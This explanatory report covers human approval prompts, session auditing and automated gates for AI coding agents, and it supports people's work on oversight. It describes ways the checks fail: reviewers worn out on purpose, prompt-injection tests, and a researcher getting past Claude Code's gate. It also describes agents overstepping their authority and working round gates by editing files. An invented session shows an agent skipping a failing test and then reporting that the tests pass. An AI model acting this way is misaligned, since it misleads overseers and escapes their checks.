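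Excluding the call to the airport, which most people allowed, participants who saw every prompt approved about 32% of the unrequested actions. The model-review group approved 40%, and the rules group approved 61% of those that reached it. Even 32% is high for actions such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Long exposure can't explain these approvals, since the whole study took about 11 minutes. More time for each decision also didn't lead to more refusals. People who saw all 18 prompts spent an average of 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each. The model-review group spent 120 seconds on ten prompts, or 12 seconds each, and refused slightly less often. The comparison isn't exact, because the model had removed eight easy requests that people could answer quickly.

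Some participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, everyone said how the assistant should handle eight example actions. In the rules group, 56 prompts were for an unrequested action that the participant had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 people in the group approved at least one. An action seems harder to refuse when it sounds useful in the middle of a task than when it appears on a list, though Yan's data can't establish why.

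The three experiments differ in how common the bad requests were.

| Experiment | Bad requests shown to each person | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one, in some cases after 50 or more ordinary prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Participants refused far more often where bad requests were frequent, which is consistent with habituation. But Yan's participants saw a plain-language description of each action, while Anthropic's testers saw a command, and the participants and tasks also differed. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to rarity. The results do suggest two reasons approval prompts fail. People approve about half of bad requests even when they expect them and have only a few decisions to make, and they are unlikely to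 sustain even that level of scrutiny when bad requests are rare and prompts are numerous.

### How asking more often could stop fewer harms

If attention runs out, a program that asks about every action could be less safe than one that asks about some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A gate gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. That person catches every harmful action until they have answered a certain number of prompts, called their capacity. Each prompt beyond it lowers their chance of catching a harmful action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. In symbols, the chance at prompt ℓ is

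r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th prompt, catches 70% of harmful actions at the 40th and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 actions, ten of them harmful, under three settings of the approval gate. The lax setting requires approval for five actions, three of them harmful. The moderate setting requires it for 25, eight of them harmful. The strictest requires it for all 100, and every tenth prompt is for a harmful action. Under the strictest setting, the reviewer's chances of catching the ten harmful actions are, in order, 100%, 100%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and then 20% for each of the last four, for a total of 5.2 expected catches.

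| Prompts | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 25 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

A gate of intermediate strictness gives the best result. The strictest gate catches every harmful action but exhausts the reviewer, who then approves almost half of them. The lax gate lets too much through without review.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions. With a capacity of 25, the safest gate sent about 64% of the actions to a person for approval, and 42% of the dangerous ones still ran, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the safest gate sent about 72%, and 22% of the dangerous ones ran, compared with 39% when every action was sent. These results are evidence against asking every time, but they don't support asking rarely, since the safest gate still sent most actions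 to a person. Turan deliberately filled the collection with hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. An ordinary session contains far fewer dangerous actions, so the best share to send would probably be lower there, provided the gate could pick out the right ones.

The model has a best middle setting because it assumes that reviewers tire in this way. Turan says so, and calls for a study that measures the decline in real people. Anthropic's experiment suggests that reviewers do decline, but its testers started far below the model's perfect reviewer. With the testers' figures, the reviewer who gets 25 prompts has a catch rate of 17% and stops about 1.4 of the ten harmful actions. The reviewer who gets 100 prompts catches at most 17% of five harmful actions and about 5% of the other five, and so stops at most 1.1. Asking less often is still slightly better, but more than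 eight of the ten harmful actions run either way. If people are this poor at spotting danger when they are fresh, changing the number of prompts will help much less than it does in the model.

The model also assumes a fixed set of dangerous actions, but reasonable reviewers may disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for people, but the result suggests that some approvals reflect tolerance for risk rather than a failure to read.

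An attacker could also use up a reviewer's attention on purpose. In another simulation, again with a capacity of 25, one malicious action follows a stream of harmless ones. A cautious gate prompts the reviewer for 88% of harmless actions, so 50 of them produce 44 prompts. That is well past the reviewer's capacity, and the malicious action gets through about 40% of the time. A gate that prompts for 26% of harmless actions doesn't tire the reviewer until the attacker has added about 100 of them. The attack's success rate then rises, reaching the model's maximum of roughly 80% by about 250 harmless actions.

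## The case for recording sessions and auditing them afterwards

Unlike a developer answering approval prompts, a reviewer who audits sessions afterwards decides when to do the work and which sessions are worth reading. The agent also works without interrupting anyone.

An auditor also has more information than someone answering an approval prompt. The prompt shows a command before it runs, whereas a full session record shows what led up to the command, what it did and how the session ended. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw a log of earlier events, and an auditor can also see what happened afterwards.

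Whether this saves any attention depends on how much of the record someone reads. Suppose 20 developers each run ten sessions a day, with five prompts in each. Answering all 1,000 prompts would take about 4.5 hours, at the 16.3 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for a conventional prompt. Reading all 200 records at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours. If a program picks the ten most suspicious sessions, reading their records takes an hour and 40 minutes. But ten sessions picked at random would include, on average, only 5% of those in which something went wrong, so the saving is worthwhile only if the program selects well.

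Supporters of auditing also expect the findings to improve the rules. Refusing an approval prompt stops one call, while an auditor who compares many sessions can tell a recurring mistake from an isolated one and write a rule that covers every later session. However, the first harm has already happened by the time anyone reads about it.

### Replacing prompts or adding to them

People who favour recording disagree about what should happen to approval prompts. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to replacing them. It argues that people can often judge an action more easily by its result than by reading the code that would carry it out, provided that the action is reversible or the damage it can do is limited. Anthropic's exemption for edits inside the project follows similar reasoning.

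Others want a record in addition to checks. In TechRadar's *Tame your AI gremlins before the chaos becomes permanent*, the chief executive of Tailscale, which sells network-access software, argues that every action should be traceable to a known user or purpose, and that a program should also check each tool call against a policy when the agent makes it. Otherwise, people have to reconstruct the intent after an incident, often from logs that show "the bot" did something but not who started it or which policy applied. The article's test is whether staff woken at 3 a.m. could explain who authorised an action and why the system allowed it. Records can provide that explanation only if they are designed to include both facts.

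Another argument for keeping sessions has little to do with safety. According to juri.dev's *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history*, version control shows who committed a line and when, but the reasons for it may exist only in an agent's session. The article cites Thomas Dohmke, the former chief executive of GitHub, who ranks session logs as second in importance only to the code. Both men have products to sell in this area, since the article's author works on a tool that captures sessions and Dohmke is building another, Entire. The article doesn't call for fewer approval prompts, but tools built to preserve reasons could also give auditors evidence.

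### Access first, review later

The idea of acting first and checking later is older than language models. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes an employee who comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline. Someone has changed the printer's configuration, the employee doesn't have permission to fix it, and the administrator can't be found. Refusing the repair protects the configuration file but makes the employee miss the deadline.

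Povey divides actions into three classes: legitimate actions, which the rules explicitly allow; dangerous actions, which the rules explicitly forbid; and questionable actions, which may be reasonable but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. Conventional access control permits only legitimate actions. "Optimistic" access control also permits questionable ones, but records them and lets an administrator decide later whether to reverse them. Dangerous actions remain blocked, so even in this early argument for checking afterwards, some checks happen beforehand.

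The scheme requires every permitted operation to have a second operation that can return the data to a valid state. The system must keep an append-only log with enough information to reconstruct and reverse each operation. Povey also assumes that users are generally trustworthy, that they seldom need questionable actions and that an administrator can repair any damage. Povey favours strict control for accounting, where the main risk is fraud, and considers optimistic control better suited to urgent, collaborative work such as health care.

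The framework in *A posteriori compliance control* (Etalle and Winsborough, 2007) relies on deterrence. It uses logs to verify that users had authority for what they did, and releases data only to people who work on auditable systems and face a penalty if an audit finds a violation. This can work where prevention often fails, such as when a file moves to a system that doesn't enforce the original policy, but Etalle and Winsborough present it as a complement to prevention. *Deployment of a posteriori access control using IHE ATNA*, which applies the idea to health-care logs, points out that deterrence also needs proof. The log must therefore contain whatever details would establish a violation.

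Hospitals use a similar arrangement in emergencies, when a doctor may need a patient record that the normal rules put off limits. Many systems offer "break-the-glass" access, a name that comes from breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm, according to *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*. The American Medical Association describes systems that ask the user for extra authentication and a specific reason before opening a restricted record, and compliance staff then monitor each access. Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes a system that first warns the user that it will log the event. Access lasts until the user logs out, the hospital's privacy officer receives a report, and a registered patient gets an email.

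Overrides meant for exceptional cases can become routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital whose staff could override the normal restrictions. Staff did so too often and too widely for the overrides to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and so many of the stated reasons were predefined or uninformative, that Rostad and Edsberg considered an audit for misuse infeasible. The hospital had postponed judging each access until afterwards, when there were too many entries to judge realistically. Something like approval fatigue affected the staff who gave empty reasons, and would have affected any auditor who had to read them.

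The same study gives some support for auditing. Where staff had given informative reasons, Rostad and Edsberg could use them as starting points for better access rules. Frequent overrides for the same good reason suggest that the rule is wrong, and this pattern is easier to see in a log than in a series of separate approvals.

### Judging actions by their results

GoEX applied after-the-fact checking to language-model agents. It is a host program that carries out actions generated by a model, including web requests, database operations and file changes. Patil and colleagues call checking an action before it runs "pre-facto validation" and checking its outcome "post-facto validation". In their example, an assistant with access to a user's email sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. With an ordinary email program, the user would have looked at the recipient before clicking "Send".

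GoEX therefore needs to make mistakes less harmful. Where it can, it pairs an action with one that reverses it, such as deleting a Slack message after sending it. Application developers can supply these pairs, or a model can generate them. GoEX records whether a generated reversal worked, with the aim that the model gets it wrong at most once. Sending an email can't be reliably reversed, so GoEX limits which credentials the agent receives, an approach called damage confinement in the paper. For a request to send a Slack message, the agent receives the user's Slack credentials but not their bank credentials.

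For some databases, GoEX can hold a change open until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the change can be reversed, but other users may have to wait. It also mixes audit with approval, because the user decides before the change becomes permanent. But the user judges an actual result, which may be easier than judging a proposed command.

Patil and colleagues concede that their preference for checking results is partly philosophical. They would rather taste a cake than check its recipe, but they might prefer to check the process behind an audit report. Software needs both kinds of check, because running a repaired program shows whether it works but not whether the agent sent a password to an outside server along the way. The paper reports no experiment on whether people catch more mistakes by looking at results.

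Newer recording tools preserve the process, which GoEX treats as secondary. They also use something like the session identifier GoEX proposed, which would let a service trace an agent's actions and perhaps reverse them as a group. Claude Code's telemetry attaches a session identifier to every event, which helps with tracing but doesn't reverse anything.

### What changes when the user is a software agent

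The threat of an audit deters AI agents less well than it deters people. A hospital employee who opens a neighbour's record may be fired, a penalty that can't be applied to a language model. Telling the model that someone will review the recording only adds another instruction that it may fail to follow. A penalty could still influence the developer who chose the agent's settings or the company that deployed it, provided the recording connects the action to them, but it would have less effect on a mistake that neither of them chose or foresaw.

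The administrator's other response in Povey's scheme, withdrawing the privilege, suits AI agents much better. A company can apply a new deny rule to every later session, and the rule will work even if the model has learned nothing. Agents may also repeat one another's mistakes because they run on the same model. If the same mistake occurs in 1% of 200 daily sessions, it will cause about ten incidents in a five-day week. One audit finding can therefore prevent many later incidents, but more will occur the longer the audit takes.

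The assumption that questionable actions are rare is doubtful, because an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, many of which no rule has classified. The assumption that users can generally be trusted is even weaker when the agent reads web pages that may contain hidden instructions. Only the assumption that someone can repair the damage depends mainly on the action rather than on who took it.

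Povey's example of an untrusted program fits coding agents better than the trusted employee does. An administrator may let such a program write to the file system if the operating system can detect and reverse its changes. This can work even if the program is untrustworthy and punishment can't deter it, but the system must record every change and be able to undo the effects. These conditions are much easier to meet for project files than for email.

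### How recording works

The simplest source is the transcript that the agent's host program keeps, such as Claude Code's local session files. According to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, each line has its own identifier, the previous message's identifier, a session identifier, a timestamp, the working directory and the version-control branch. A reviewer can use these identifiers to put the events in order and match each result to the call that produced it.

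Willison (2025) warned that Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default. tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the storage location and retention period*, discovered the same limit after looking for a conversation more than a month old. Anthropic now keeps transcripts from its desktop app indefinitely unless a setting or company policy limits them. But a team that discovers a fault six weeks after a terminal session may find the transcript gone, unless someone changed the retention setting or copied the file.

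Telemetry sends events to another machine as the agent works. Claude Code and Codex both support OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting measurements and logs from software. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the Codex export logs every model request. Claude Code exports metrics, log events and traces. Metrics are totals, such as the number of sessions. Log events describe individual instructions, model requests and tool results, and are the most useful for an audit. Traces, which are still in beta, link an interaction to the model requests and tool calls made during it.

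The default log leaves out much of what an auditor needs. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, users have to turn telemetry on, and it then omits the text of instructions, model responses and commands unless they enable each of these. Spencer Niemi, writing for the log-search company Elastic, says every event includes the user's identity, the session, the instruction it belongs to and its position in the sequence. Tool results add the tool's name, how long it ran and whether it succeeded. Events from Claude Cowork can also include the permission mode and the gate's verdict, according to Anthropic, so a reviewer can tell calls that passed the gate from calls it could not check.

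Hooks are another way to collect this information. A hook is a small program that the host program or the version-control system runs at a set moment, such as the end of a tool call or the creation of a commit. The team can choose what a hook saves and where, but hooks capture only the moments for which someone has installed one.

These methods may not capture what happens inside a command. If the agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command and the script's output, but may not list the files it changed. Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to programs it starts. Recording in the operating system can fill this gap. Povey's prototype for the Solaris system intercepted programs' requests to the operating system, checked them against a policy, and saved information for reversing file changes. A network proxy can log the addresses that programs contact. Such logs are large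 and don't include the developer's instruction, so a reviewer has to match them with the transcript by time or process.

### Connecting sessions to code

Entire uses hooks to connect sessions with commits. Agent hooks collect the instructions, transcript, tool calls and changed files. When someone commits the work, a Git hook adds a line to the commit message with the identifier of a "Checkpoint". Entire uses this word for a stored record of how the change was made, although it usually means a saved state that files can be restored to. According to Entire's *Security & Privacy*, a Checkpoint contains the instructions, the transcript and the paths of changed files, but not the files' contents, which are in the commit. Scarlett (2026), writing for the company, argues that teammates can then see how a change was made instead of relying on the changed lines alone.

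An index built on commits can miss the sessions that matter most. Entire may not create a Checkpoint if the agent changed no files in the repository or if nobody made a commit. An agent could therefore delete a remote database without leaving a Checkpoint. Users can attach a missed session to a Checkpoint afterwards, but they have to know that it's worth attaching.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format for tracing lines of code to the conversations that produced them. A reader uses version control to find the commit that last changed a line, looks up the trace for that commit and file, and finds the range that includes the line. The range lists the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and may link to the conversation. The format has no standard field for commands and does not specify where tools should store the data.

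Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the proposal's supporters. Thoughtworks (2026) was more cautious in April, putting the proposal in its "Assess" category after seeing early interest from teams. The specification is still a draft, and the version number in its own example, "0.1.0", does not match its published rules for that field. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a broader format that combines this kind of attribution with a session record of messages, tool calls, reasoning and other events.

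Suppose the agent's repair to the date test broke another test. The table below illustrates the differences between these records with invented entries from the end of that session. Each event would also include the session identifier, developer's account, model name, working directory and branch.

| Event | Time | Type | Content | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10:04:37 | tool call | edit `dates.py`, lines 41–44 | allowed, project file | old and new lines saved |
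| 15 | 10:04:52 | tool call | `pytest` | allowed by gate | 211 tests passed, 1 failed in `test_timezones.py` |
| 16 | 10:05:20 | tool call | `pytest --ignore=test_timezones.py` | allowed by gate | 204 tests passed |
| 17 | 10:05:41 | tool call | `git commit -am "Fix date test" && git push` | allowed by gate | server accepted commit 4e1c9a7 |
| 18 | 10:05:49 | answer | "I fixed the date test, and the tests pass." | none | session ended |

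The agent skipped the file with the failing test and did not mention this in its final answer. A reviewer reading only the changed lines would see a plausible repair. Claude Code's default telemetry would show a failed command followed by a successful one, but not the `--ignore` option that explains the difference. Agent Trace could attribute lines 41–44 to the conversation but has no standard place to record events 15 to 17. The full transcript has everything a reviewer needs to spot the problem.

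### Three kinds of replay

The simplest kind of replay is reading the record step by step. It changes nothing, and it is the only kind that always shows the events as they were recorded. Entire's command-line tool lets a reviewer search for a Checkpoint by phrase or meaning, read a summary and then open the full transcript. Reading events 15 to 17 shows that the agent pushed its work after a test had failed, but not whether a real defect caused the failure.

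The reviewer can check whether the repair caused the time-zone test to fail by checking out commit 4e1c9a7 in a sandboxed copy of the environment and re-running the commands, including the full test suite. If the test fails again there but passes on the previous commit, the repair probably caused the failure. The sandbox must block the push or direct it to a dummy server, or the replay will push to the real server again.

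An exact copy is hard to make because the reviewer needs the same files, library versions, test data and responses from outside services, and a web page that the agent read may have changed since. Temporary files may also be missing. Entire keeps snapshots of the working files during a session but deletes them after a successful push once the session has ended cleanly. The reviewer would then have the transcript and the committed files, but perhaps not a script that the agent wrote and removed.

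The remaining kind of replay re-runs the model. The reviewer gives it the conversation up to some point, such as the failed test at event 15, and checks what it outputs next. If the model outputs the same call, the replay program returns the stored result without running anything. If it outputs a different call, no stored result exists, so the program must stop, run the new call in a sandbox or invent a result. The input must match the original, including the vendor's instructions and the list of tools, which an ordinary transcript may omit. According to Panther, a security-monitoring company, Claude Code can save complete model requests and responses to files if a user turns this on.

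Even with the same input, the model may not repeat its choice. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program running it usually picks one partly at random. A different word early in the output can lead to a different command. Patil and colleagues also point out that vendors can keep changing the models they host, so the model that made the original choice may no longer be available. If a model had an independent 95% chance of repeating each call, it would repeat a session of eight calls about 66% of the time (0.95^8) and one of 50 calls about 8% of the time.

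A single re-run therefore can't establish why the agent acted as it did, and a different outcome doesn't mean the record is false. Repeated runs are more useful. If the model excludes the failing test in 12 of 20 runs restarted from event 15, the behavior probably affects other sessions. If it does so only once, a new rule may be less urgent.

### From a recorded session to a new rule

Nobody can recover details that the software never saved, so the team has to decide before a session starts whether to keep commands and results, how long to keep them, and where to send them. Administrators can centrally lock the destination of Claude Code's telemetry, but Anthropic notes that a developer can still turn off a type of export unless the administrator also sets the option for that type. A team can find work for which no record arrived by comparing its list of sessions with its commits.

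The next step is triage, which means choosing which sessions to read. A program can look for deletions, access to secrets, connections to unfamiliar addresses or calls that the gate could not check. In the example, a useful signal would be a failed test run followed by a narrower one and then a push. Formal methods can do some of this work. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) presents a way to check privacy policies against an incomplete log, reducing the policy step by step as more information becomes available. This works for rules that someone can state precisely, such as "never upload this folder", but is less help with permitted actions that weren't what the developer wanted.

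Triage should also include a few sessions chosen at random. If reviewers read only the sessions that a program flags, they can't estimate how many bad ones it misses. If the check runs only at night, the push at 10:05 would go undetected for at least several hours, during which colleagues could build on the faulty code. Claude Code sends log events every five seconds by default, so a program checking them as they arrive could raise an alert within a minute, though a person would still have to look at it.

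A person or another model then reads the selected sessions. A generated summary saves time but may repeat the agent's omission, so the reader needs to check the summary against the calls and results. In this case, the reader would compare the developer's instruction with the two test commands, confirm that nobody had asked the agent to exclude a file, and re-run the tests in a copy. The finding should give the event numbers, the effect and the setting that let the action through, so that people know what to fix.

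The team then fixes the time-zone fault or reverts the commit, and warns anyone who has already used it. The team should also search older records for the same sequence, because the agent may have hidden failures in the same way in other sessions.

The last step is to change a rule. Having the server run the full suite before it accepts a push would be more reliable than a deny rule for `--ignore`, because the result wouldn't depend on which tests the agent ran. A deny rule would be easy to write, but it would block legitimate uses, and the agent could still skip the test by other means, such as editing the test settings. The team can first try a proposed rule on stored sessions and count how many harmless pushes it would have stopped. Those sessions can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so the team also has to watch what happens once the rule is in force.

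## The case for automated checks and containment

A rule from an audit prevents harm only if a program enforces it in later sessions. Some people would make such programs the main safeguard. An automated gate would check each tool call before it runs, a sandbox would limit what any call can reach, and people would decide the few remaining cases. A gate isn't subject to the fatigue that seemed to affect the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and it acts before damage occurs, while an audit comes afterwards.

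Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, add that frequent prompts lead people to choose less protective settings. At OpenAI, where they work, a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command that begins with "python". One settings file let the agent start a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts. A weaker check may therefore protect people better than a stricter one that they turn off.

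### How Claude Code's gate decides

Claude Code runs each tool call through a fixed sequence of checks and stops at the first one that applies. The developer's allow, ask and deny rules generally come first. Next, the host program lets through reads and most edits to files in the working directory. Nearly everything else goes to the gate, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

In March 2026, Anthropic described the gate as a language model that works in two stages. The model first outputs a single yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. Most calls pass at this stage. If it decides to block a call, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning at length, and can reverse the decision.

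The gate receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Otherwise, an agent could cause the gate to make a bad decision by claiming that a branch was its own, and instructions aimed at the gate could reach it through a web page. When both kinds of text were included, the gate did worse on Anthropic's test of agents that overstep. When it received only tool calls, the gate missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

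If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the developer never named a job, a gate that doesn't receive results can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. The gate would also have missed the problem in the invented session from the previous section, because it would have received a test command, a second test command that skipped one file, and a push, with nothing to show that a test had failed in between. The default rules do block an agent from disabling tests that guard security, but the skipped test concerned time zones.

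A separate program scans tool results for hostile instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's context.

Anthropic's configuration guide sets out four levels of rules for the gate, written in ordinary language. Hard denials apply whatever the developer says, and the built-in one covers sending data to outsiders. Soft denials cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history on the server. A listed exception can lift a soft denial, and so can a developer who names the exact action, for example by writing "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

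Allow rules take effect before the gate, so the commands they allow could skip it. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python command, and restores them when the session leaves that mode. Narrow rules stay in force, but according to the configuration guide, even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through unchecked. Developers can prevent this with a setting that sends almost every shell command to the gate, but each command then waits for a decision.

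After a block, the agent usually receives the name of the rule it broke. Approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the gate lacks information about the company's systems, though they could also come from an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. A scripted run may have nobody to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit, but now it only withholds the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

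### The March error rates and what changed later

In its March post, Anthropic reported testing the gate on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

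The second stage makes the gate usable, but it also makes the gate miss more than twice as many real oversteps. If each harmless call had an independent 8.5% chance of being blocked, about 99% of sessions with 50 such calls would have at least one block. With a 0.4% chance, about 18% would.

The 17% figure is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The collection also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it misses any oversteps that nobody noticed.

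These are early figures for a gate that has since changed. Its default model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's server does the checking instead. The gate now receives the project's standing instructions and, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, a report on whether there is any. It also checks whether a push would go to a public or a private repository. The current defaults are looser in at least one respect, since they allow pushes straight to a repository's main branch, which the March rules blocked. Anthropic's August article reports different tests and gives no new rates for the three March collections.

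### Codex's Auto-review

Codex relies first on its sandbox, then on a second agent that acts as a gate. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this agent reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, such as a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network request or an edit outside the permitted folders.

Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox already permitted 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times, so people answered three requests instead of 720. The proportions would differ for a team whose work needs the network more often.

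This reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's gate, including relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore trace where a job number came from, but hostile text in a tool result may also reach it. If it refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50 in the same turn, Codex stops the turn. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

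OpenAI tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped and 99.3% of those prompted by hidden instructions to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed with that judgment.

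The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The user's answer counted as correct, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The result shows that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but provides almost no evidence about its safety.

OpenAI reports that its testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. It also acknowledges that a model that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

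### Attacks on the gates

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing Claude Code's gate in a pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and threats related to AI safety. Apollo first shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the gate, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then ran a second set that Anthropic had not seen.

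Across both sets, the share of attacks the gate missed fell from 12% to 7%. The second set is a fairer test because it excludes the attacks Anthropic had worked on. In that set, the gate caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger gate also blocked more harmless work.

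Anthropic commissioned the second test from a company called Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios in which material the agent read contained hidden instructions, such as to leak data or commit fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, giving 720 attempts per model and setting.

| Models and setting | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each |
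| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

This is good evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks, but it does little to show that the gate helped, because the same company's models resisted nearly all of them without it. The Codex results are better evidence for automated checks. Moving from full access to Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%, although the sandbox may account for part of that reduction.

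The perfect score is also less certain than it would be with 720 independent attempts, because the ten runs of each scenario are close to repeats of a single attack. With only 72 scenarios, the gate and model together could still be vulnerable to about 4% of similar ones. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both products, so the test left out the protections in the vendors' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

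In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he had got past Claude Code's gate. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed. He paraphrased the company as saying that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

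Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Unrequested harm of level 7 or above occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those under the gate. The gap appeared at every severity level.

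These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and 20 in each mode contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the modes were equally dangerous. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if an attempt blocked by the gate was enough to trigger a flag. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined in either mode or what triggered the flags.

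Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they change production systems, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work. Self-selection could also have made auto mode look worse, because developers who leave an agent working for hours in auto mode give it more time to do damage. Many manual sessions probably had broad allow rules, so some of the harm may have come from commands that never produced a prompt.

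Anthropic ran this comparison itself. The result is consistent with the gate doing better than ordinary clicking, but it can't show how much better, or whether the gate caused the difference.

### Working out what the user authorised

Many of the hardest cases for a gate are actions that are fine on one target and harmful on another. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of such cases, using 128 requests to do things like clean up branches or cancel jobs. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how much the action could affect and how sensitive the environment was. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%).

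Part of the problem was the exemption for project files. When the expected command was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing files directly, and the gate never checked those edits. Among the calls it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, and Machine Heart's article is a second-hand account. Still, the result suggests that the gate is weak at judging what the user had agreed to, which is the same weakness Anthropic found in March.

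A gate might work better if it used predictions of each user's preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share in various situations. They then predicted each person's new answers from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, rising to 94.4% for high-confidence predictions. Accuracy was 66.9% without any earlier answers from the person, and a few answers improved it considerably.

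The study concerned data sharing, not shell commands, and accuracy at predicting users' answers would be a misleading goal for a coding agent. A program that always predicted "approve" would match Claude Code users' answers 97% of the time without blocking any actions. People in the study also often gave too much or too little permission, so a program that learned their choices would learn their mistakes.

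### Trying a command before allowing it

Knowing exactly what the user wants doesn't help if the gate can't predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only the build files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in each project defines what `clean` does. A gate that judges only the command's text receives the same input in both cases.

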